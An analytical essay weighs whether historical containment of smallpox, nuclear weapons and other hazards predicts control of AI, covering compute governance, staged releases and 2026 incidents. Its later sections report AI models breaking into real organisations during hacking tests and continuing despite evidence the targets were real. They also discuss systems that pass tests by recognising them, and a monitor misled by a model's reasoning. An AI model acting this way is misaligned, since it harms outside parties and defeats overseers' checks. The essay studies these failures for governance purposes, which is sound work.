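People may also get better at control with practice. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that if the yearly risk of war falls by a constant proportion, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100 percent, however high the risk was at first. If a 10 percent risk of failure falls by a tenth after each episode, the chance of getting through ten episodes is 51 percent. The chance of never failing is 36 percent, whereas it would be zero if the risk stayed constant.

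The improvement has to continue at the same pace, though. Avenhaus and colleagues also show that eventual war becomes certain again if the proportional reduction itself shrinks steadily. For example, if the risk fell by 10 percent after the first episode, 9 percent after the second, 8.1 percent after the third and so on, it would level off at about 3.6 percent per episode.

These assumptions lead to very different answers for the same ten episodes, each starting from a 90 percent success rate:

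| Assumption | Chance of no lasting failure in ten episodes |
|---|---|
| Risk rises by a tenth after each episode | 17% |
| Constant risk, no recovery | 35% |
| People learn only from failures, no recovery | 35% |
| Risk falls by a tenth after each episode | 51% |
| Half of failures recoverable | 60% |
| Half recoverable, and the first failure cuts the risk to 1% | 67% |
| Half recoverable, and risk falls by a tenth after each episode | 72% |
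| Risk halves after each episode | 81% |
| Nine in ten failures recoverable | 90% |

Relying on the optimistic rows requires evidence that people learn from success, and the shuttle's history is discouraging. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at different points in the programme. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell a great deal only after events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia had made those causes obvious. It also rose at times, for instance when managers gave up safety margin for better performance.

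If people learn only from failures, learning doesn't raise the chance of ten successes in a row, because the risk stays at 10 percent until the first failure. Learning can help after that if people recover, as NASA did when it redesigned the shuttle and flew again after losing seven astronauts on Challenger. It offers no protection against a hazard if people can't recover from the first failure.

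## Judging how far the past cases resemble AI

We can use the success rate from past cases to judge a new hazard only if the new hazard resembles the old ones. People who cite smallpox or nuclear weapons to reassure others about AI are therefore arguing by analogy.

An analogy is strong when the two cases share the features that caused the result. Suppose a neighbour grows excellent tomatoes in blue pots on a south-facing balcony. Someone else whose balcony faces south can expect good tomatoes too, whatever colour their pots are. AI and nuclear technology both began with scientific breakthroughs, and great powers have competed over both. But neither of these shared features helped keep nuclear weapons from spreading, so neither is a reason to expect the same result with AI.

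### What made restraint succeed

To find out which features mattered, we have to compare successes with failures. Scharre and Lamberth do this for arms control and conclude that success depends on whether states want control and whether control is feasible. States want it more when a weapon has little military value compared with how horrible they find it. Feasibility depends on how clear the rules are, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries have to agree.

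Some comparisons between past cases isolate a single cause fairly well. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which are far more effective. Total bans on gas and blinding lasers have largely held, whereas rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their targets collapsed in wartime.

An agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether states comply. States broke their treaty commitments on gas in the First World War, but they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 that restricts exports useful for making chemical or biological weapons. So an AI treaty would not be reassuring just because it was legally binding.

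Maas, in Verfassungsblog, adds three features that seem to have helped people give up technologies without any agreement. Development was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. A single institution owned the effort, so one decision could end it. The public disliked the idea. He thinks all three are absent or weaker for AI.

These lists come from the same history they explain, and nobody has tested them on new cases. We also don't know how much weight each feature deserves, although Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want control.

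### Eight features in four cases

Here is how smallpox, nuclear weapons, blinding lasers and advanced AI compare on the combined list. A feature is marked "helps" if it makes containment easier and "hurts" if it makes containment harder. The AI scores cover only control of its spread. Smallpox fits the list loosely, since nobody had to persuade an owner to give the virus up.

| Feature | Smallpox | Nuclear weapons | Blinding lasers | Advanced AI |
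|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value against horror | Helps: almost nobody wanted it | Mixed: extremely effective, but horrifying | Helps: lasers that dazzle temporarily do a similar job | Hurts: militaries expect large gains, and people dispute the harm |
| Clear rules | Helps: the target was zero cases | Mixed: "no bomb" is clear, but states may make nuclear fuel | Helps: a total ban on one kind of weapon | Hurts: no agreed line between safe and dangerous AI |
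| Ability to comply | Helps: a cheap vaccine that needed little training | Helps: a state can decide not to build one | Helps: armies have other ways to disable an enemy | Mixed: developers can halt large projects, but can't recall released models |
| Verification | Helps: a visible rash | Mixed: inspectors can track fuel, but missed Iraq's programme | Helps: blinded soldiers are hard to hide | Mixed: large data centres are visible, but software isn't |
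| Number of parties | Hurts: every affected country had to take part | Helps: few states can build one | Mixed: many armies could make them, but the ban asks little of each | Mixed: few leading developers, but many possible users and copiers |
| No profit along the way | Helps: nobody sold the virus | Mixed: reactors sell electricity, but half a bomb earns nothing | Helps: no civilian market for blinding people | Hurts: each better model can earn money |
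| Single owner | Mixed: nobody owned the virus, but one agency led the campaign | Helps: each programme belongs to a government | Helps: only armed forces would want them | Hurts: rival companies lead |
| Public aversion | Helps: people feared the disease | Helps: people saw what happened at Hiroshima | Helps: deliberate blinding seems especially cruel | Mixed: many people worry about AI, and many use it |

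None of the eight features clearly helps in AI's case. Nuclear weapons are the closest match of the three past cases, but they score better than AI on seven features and the same on verification. These scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several. Even so, raising every AI score by one grade would only give AI the same totals as nuclear weapons, four "helps" and four "mixed".

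*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a similar result using a different list of eight dimensions. It finds AI less favourable for coordination than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of them. Those scores are also one author's judgement, so the agreement only mildly supports the method.

Smallpox and blinding lasers had nearly every feature that makes a hazard easier to contain. Their containment is therefore weak evidence that we can control AI, which has few of those features. In military value, AI is more like the crossbow and the bomber, and attempts to restrict both weapons failed.

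Scharre and Lamberth think the closest parallel is the new military technology of the decades around 1900. States met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results. They write that a promise of "no AI" would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But states didn't have to give up industry to ban exploding bullets, and they might likewise agree to ban particular military uses of AI. Such narrow limits seem much more achievable than containing AI as a whole, but they would leave most of the hazard in place.

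### Scarce chips and a few developers

The main argument that people could contain AI as they contained the bomb is that both require specific physical inputs. A state can't make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a company can't train a leading AI model without large numbers of advanced chips. Robichaud, in Asterisk, calls computing power the most likely limiting factor for AI and points out that outsiders can locate and observe the large server clusters that provide it.

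*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a detailed plan for a "pause button". Governments would license chip production, keep a registry of who holds advanced chips and audit large data centres. Some chips would be built to need a new licence after a set amount of computation. Proposals of this kind often call for closer scrutiny of any training run that reaches 10²⁵ calculations. Parts of the plan need hardware that isn't ready, and the plan as a whole doesn't yet have the political support it needs.

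Some evidence suggests that control over chips can work. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Scharre and Lamberth, who describe this case, also warn that countries may respond by building their own chip industries, which would weaken such control over time.

The small number of leading developers also helps, because a few companies are easier to negotiate with than hundreds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that American companies, more than the American government, seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. The US defence department has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But these companies compete with one another and with developers abroad, so none of them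 can stop the technology by stopping its own work.

Rivalry between states need not prevent control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to nuclear arms control as the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements that each side could check. That record is relevant to the United States and China. It is most encouraging for limits on things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missile launchers and perhaps large data centres.

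### Copying, profit and disputed danger

Chips are a weaker control point than uranium because a developer needs the most chips while training a model, and anyone can then copy the finished model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts this with nuclear technology, where intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing borders. Once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. A thief can also make many copies of a stolen model, which is impossible with stolen plutonium.

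Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and suggest that experts revise it regularly. For example, if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ calculations today would take an eighth of that in three years. Regulators could lower the threshold to match, but they would have to watch many more data centres. Physics, by contrast, sets a lower limit on how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs.

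The commercial value of AI may be an even bigger difference. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that nuclear weapons are valuable mainly for military purposes and are partly separable from civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a government could give up the bomb and still have reactors. A company that gave up its most capable AI model would often be giving up its best product, because the abilities that make a model dangerous can be the ones customers pay for.

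People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that nuclear weapons posed a known risk from early on, and that deep fear of nuclear war was a main reason countries founded the IAEA and agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Robichaud compares AI in 2023 to nuclear science in the 1930s, when anyone who described a mushroom cloud would have sounded like a science fiction writer.

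The comparison needs updating, since AI agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026 without anyone asking them to. But no AI accident has yet affected public opinion nearly as much as Hiroshima did. Even after Hiroshima, control came slowly, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty following 23 years later.

### Comparisons with other technologies

Nuclear weapons are not the only candidate. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the think tank RAND, compares generative AI with four technologies and asks when each would be a useful model:

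| Technology | How governance went | When it would be a useful model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Only ten states acquired weapons, fewer than many feared | If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that people can monitor |
| Internet | Developers governed it through shared standards | If AI poses little danger |
| Encryption | American export controls failed to stop the software from spreading | Mainly as a warning against relying on control of software |
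| Genetic engineering | An early pause held, but later rules did not stop the editing of human embryos | If AI is dangerous but cheap to build |

Genetic engineering is an especially useful case because it includes both a success and a failure. In the 1970s, scientists worried that altered microbes might cause cancer, so they voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the research could resume. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in violation of Chinese regulations and despite repeated public warnings. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

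Vermeer attributes the difference largely to agreement among the people involved. The researchers of the 1970s were a small community with a narrow technical question about safety. Embryo editing raised wider ethical questions, involved more people and attracted more commercial interest. AI looks more like embryo editing. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but developers ignored it, including many who had signed it.

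Vermeer concludes that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them." Different stages of AI development do resemble different past cases. Training a leading model is expensive and needs large data centres, so nuclear controls offer some guidance. Once someone releases the model, the failure to contain encryption software is a better guide.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the comparison because the technologies differ so much. Hatz replies that it can be useful even without a close resemblance, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows what might go wrong, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan,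 which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. Several scholars infer that rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the argument from past successes, because a useful concept or warning gives us no reason to expect that people will succeed in controlling AI. The review may also make the analogy look more popular than it is. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and people who thought the comparison hopeless had little reason to write such works.

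### Hazards that don't know anyone is watching

All these comparisons concern who has a technology. They say much less about how to make an AI system behave.

A smallpox patient's rash looked the same whether or not a health worker was in the village, and a warhead doesn't change during an inspection. Malaria parasites and mosquitoes did overcome the chemicals people used against them, but only because the resistant ones survived and bred, and none of them could predict what the campaign would try next.

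A capable AI system could, in principle, work out what its overseers look for and when. Passing a safety test would then be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe system always passes, and an unsafe one recognises the test and passes 95 percent of the time. A pass would multiply the odds that the system is safe by only about 1.05. Repeating the test a hundred times would add little if the unsafe system passed each time for the same reason.

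The closest precedents for this problem involve people. Iraq and the Soviet Union, for example, hid weapons programmes by anticipating what outsiders would look for. That is discouraging, but unlike weapons inspectors, AI developers can copy a system, run it through the same situation thousands of times and examine its internal workings.

Nuclear power is another possible precedent, because its regulators do try to control how a machine behaves. Hatz describes proposals to borrow their methods for AI. Developers would have to show in advance that certain risks were below a set limit, and report accidents and near misses. These rules seem sensible, but reactors don't run differently because a regulator is watching, so nuclear power's safety record can't show that the rules would work on a system that might change its behavior when watched.

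Threats of retaliation may not restrain an AI system either. Scharre and Lamberth think armies keep their agreements in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with it. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control might have no cities or soldiers to threaten.

For control of behaviour, then, we have almost no reference class, and the past cases support neither optimism nor pessimism about it.

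### Thirty years and 3.6 months

Even if AI closely resembled nuclear weapons, control might come too late. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that the first international nuclear authority, the IAEA, took more than a decade after the Second World War to build. Robichaud estimates that a stronger system of controls took about three decades. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* also concludes that peaceful stability can take decades to establish.

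AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

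Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach about 270 hours in one year and 2,700 in two, which is more than a year of full-time work. No trend like this can continue for thirty years, which would allow for 100 doublings, but even two or three more years of it would produce systems very different from those that today's rules address.

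The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. But at this rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

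A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the trend by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so progress on real work is slower than METR's doubling time suggests.

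Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

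Comparing a doubling time with the age of a treaty system is still a little unfair, because nuclear technology also moved quickly at first. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded seven years later. Nonproliferation controls had time to develop because each new state had to build its own bomb, which usually took years. But people can copy a finished AI model in hours, and the best openly downloadable models trail the leading ones by months.

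Governments can sometimes act faster than they did with nuclear weapons. The restrictions on Huawei did not need a treaty, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as a model for urgent work. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that AI institutions comparable to the nuclear ones may take "years or decades" to build. On METR's trend, the time horizons of AI systems would double ten times in just three years. An agency that took three years to set up would therefore face systems with time horizons about 1,000 times as long as when planning began.

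## Checking AI's own record

AI developers have been trying to contain their own models since 2019, and these attempts provide direct evidence about containing AI, without relying on analogy. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a reason for making them in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said people who build very powerful AI will need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and have to generate their own if none exist. A few examples now exist, most of them from 2026.

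### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news articles, but withheld the full version. It first released a version 8 percent of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In a staged release like this, a developer gives access to a model in steps, by model size or by group of users.

The main fear about GPT-2 was cheap propaganda and spam. In one test by Cornell researchers, 72 percent of readers judged articles written with the model credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full version, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

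The staged release limited the spread of GPT-2 for about six months, and for part of that time the limit depended on the restraint of people OpenAI did not control. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers of similar models, such as the Allen Institute for AI, had also chosen staged releases. But Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large, and by the end of the month Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had built an open-source version. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output.

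GPT-2 may have posed little danger anyway, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the staged release prevented any. Suppose the chance of seeing no misuse for nine months was 90 percent if GPT-2 was dangerous and the staged release worked, and 98 percent if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which only slightly favours the second explanation.

The period after November 2019 is more informative, because by then anyone could download the full model. If GPT-2 was dangerous, the chance of no visible disaster after that might be 30 percent, compared with 98 percent if it wasn't. The absence of a visible disaster would then favour the view that it wasn't dangerous by about 3 to 1. A defender of the staged release could reply that its nine months gave people time to prepare. If preparation raised the 30 percent to 70, the ratio would fall to 1.4 to 1. These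 figures are only illustrative, but with either estimate, the lack of a visible disaster after 2019 counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI contained a serious hazard.

People may also have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of all threats. Its detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, so if GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 product reviews on a website, the detector would catch about 95 of them. But if it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 9,900 human reviews, it would add 495 false alarms, and only about one in six flagged reviews would be fake. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. Small-scale misuse could easily have gone unnoticed, although a disaster would have been hard to miss.

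Meta's attempt to limit access to its language model LLaMA failed much faster. In February 2023 the company offered the model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later somebody posted the parameters online, and Meta had no way to recall the downloaded copies. No visible disaster followed that time either, and in July 2023 Meta released the next version openly.

The limit on access held for months in one case and about a week in the other, and no disaster followed either time. We would expect this if neither model could do much harm. The lack of a disaster in those years is good evidence that the models were weak but hardly any evidence of how well people can contain AI.

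### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because it was clearly more dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into computers) from start to finish by itself. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. In this programme, called Project Glasswing, the partners used the model to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

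The limit on access reportedly failed on the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg, a small group from a private chat channel guessed the model's web address, apparently with some help from an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors. The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

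The group reportedly said they were just curious. By the rule for scoring near misses, this case counts as mostly luck, because the last barrier to harm was the intentions of whoever guessed the address, and a criminal group could have guessed it too. But as far as anyone knows, the intruders never got the model's parameters, so Anthropic could still shut them out, which Meta couldn't do with LLaMA.

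Anthropic widened access in steps. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water or health care. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

The following week, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 went to all users, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, which worked substantially better than any earlier model's. That may well be true, but Anthropic was relying on these safeguards for the general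 public only a week after saying that nobody had good enough ones.

### Two models withdrawn overnight

On 12 June, a few days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

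*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that both models were available again on 1 July. They had been unavailable for 19 days.

This episode shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn from a very large number of users almost at once. None of the earlier hazards could be shut off this quickly. That ability is an advantage for anyone trying to control the spread of AI, as long as the model exists only on computers that the developer or its partners run.

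It is unclear whether the withdrawal was a containment success, because a success requires a real hazard and the government's written order gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the government withdrew a product for nearly three weeks and prevented little harm. Outsiders could not tell from the outcome whether the government knew of something worse.

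Limits of this kind soon became more common. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. As long as it stays secret, nobody outside can count how often officials delay a release or how often they are right to do so.

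### How long a staged release lasts

A staged release gives defenders roughly as much time as it takes someone else to match the model and release it with fewer limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview in the same month, but OpenAI kept control of its model. The defenders' head start would therefore last until someone released a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

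That model was probably GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, so it too had a small staged release. The weights were public by about the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

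Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if its rivals look careless. But the research group Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months. GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind Mythos Preview, which scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

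Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch seem to disagree mostly because they measure the lag differently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measures the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch counts back from the day of its comparison. GLM-5.3 was only 4 to 5 months behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by AISI's method.

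The lag hasn't changed much since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model whose parameters came out in November with Anthropic's model from June, which gives a lag of about five months. For general ability it may be shorter. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

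Here is roughly how long the limit mattered in four cases:

| Model | Who had access at first | Time until people could get an equivalent without that limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI and a few research partners | About 6 months |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | About a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected companies and organisations | About 5 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners | A few weeks at most, as planned |

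Each of these limits mattered for less than a year. We can't calculate a base rate from them, because they are the best-known cases and developers don't publish lists of the models they have held back.

### Whether defenders used the time

Five months helps only if defenders can find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it before attackers catch up. Mythos Preview made flaws much quicker to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

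Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious. They confirmed about 91 percent as real flaws and 62 percent as serious. Security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

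Patching is much slower because it takes people. A serious flaw that the model found in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. Volunteers maintain a lot of this software, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. The share of flaws that they have fixed depends heavily on the denominator:

| Open-source flaws counted | Fixed | Total | Share |
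|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 75 | 530 | 14% |
| All findings by early November | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Flaws in 680 projects by late November | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |

The low figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its total includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew, so 0.6 percent is too low. The figures in the last row come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That count of fixes is nearly three times VulnCheck's, four weeks later. Either the work sped up sharply or the earlier count missed many fixes.

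None of these counts covers the whole programme. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, not the flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Those companies probably did better than the volunteers, because they have paid staff and don't need to be persuaded to look at reports about their own code. Anthropic's customers, for instance, used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

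Even a defender who used the head start well remained exposed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI on the gap between the day a developer publishes a fix and the day users receive it. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing per version. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

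Mozilla had been one of the most successful users of Mythos Preview. A head start lets defenders remove many old flaws, but until users update, each new fix can show attackers where the next flaw is. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and both browsers now get weekly updates.

The value of the head start also depends on how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model had leaked in April, citing as evidence that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and not much had changed. A run of critical security flaws that people named "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite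 the right word.

Lambert's argument has the same problem as the one about GPT-2. A quiet September could mean that the hazard was moderate, or that five months of patching had worked. It doesn't show what would have happened in April, when defenders had had no time to prepare. GLM-5.3 should eventually provide clearer evidence than GPT-2 did, because its abilities are a serious concern and nobody can withdraw it. If 2027 passes without major damage from models like this, Lambert's view will look much stronger.

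### Models that broke into real systems

All of these cases concern who can use a model. The best evidence on controlling a model's behaviour comes from a group of incidents in 2026 in which models entered real computer systems during tests.

OpenAI was the first to disclose such a case, the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents of the same general kind, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Meta and Google also confirmed cases, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). AISI reported another on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers in that case had deliberately given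 the company's Mythos 5 access to the internet.

Anthropic has published the most about what went wrong. Its September assessment covers the three incidents from July and a fourth that Anthropic found later. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside company. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target but broke into real organisations instead.

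In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had concluded that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm to finish a task.

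The models differed in how badly they behaved. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake. Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers replayed its run and made it clearer that the systems were real, it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

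Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. These are the company's conclusions about its own products. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, and will give METR access to Anthropic staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

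### What to divide the incidents by

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million. Most of those runs gave the model no chance to do this kind of harm, so both rates understate how often it causes harm when it has the chance. Similarly, if one house in a town of 10,000 is burgled, the burglary rate is very low, but if that was the only unlocked house, the rate for unlocked houses is 100 percent.

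A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had accidental access to the internet and a reason to use it. Nobody has published that number, but Anthropic has tested models in a replica of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of these tests. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to in about 30 percent.

The estimated rate for nearly the same behaviour runs from one in 120 million to four in five. The lower figure mostly measures how rarely the company's setup went wrong. The higher one is more relevant to control of behaviour, although it comes from an artificial test. In every replica where the newer models did harm, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

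The count of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic first disclosed its incidents in July, after OpenAI's case prompted it to search its records. The search skipped one set of records, so it missed an incident from January. Anyone counting Anthropic's disclosed incidents in June would have found none and might have concluded that its record was clean.

The second, much larger search found the same four incidents and nothing as serious, which suggests that Anthropic's files contain few others of this kind. But AI did much of the reading in both searches. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the old incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the harm as not real. A search that uses one Claude model to judge another could have the same weakness.

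AI developers that disclose the most incidents look the most dangerous, as with nuclear near misses. A developer that has reported none may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have decided not to disclose them.

### What kept the harm small

As far as anyone has reported, none of these incidents caused a disaster. How reassuring that is depends on what stopped the harm.

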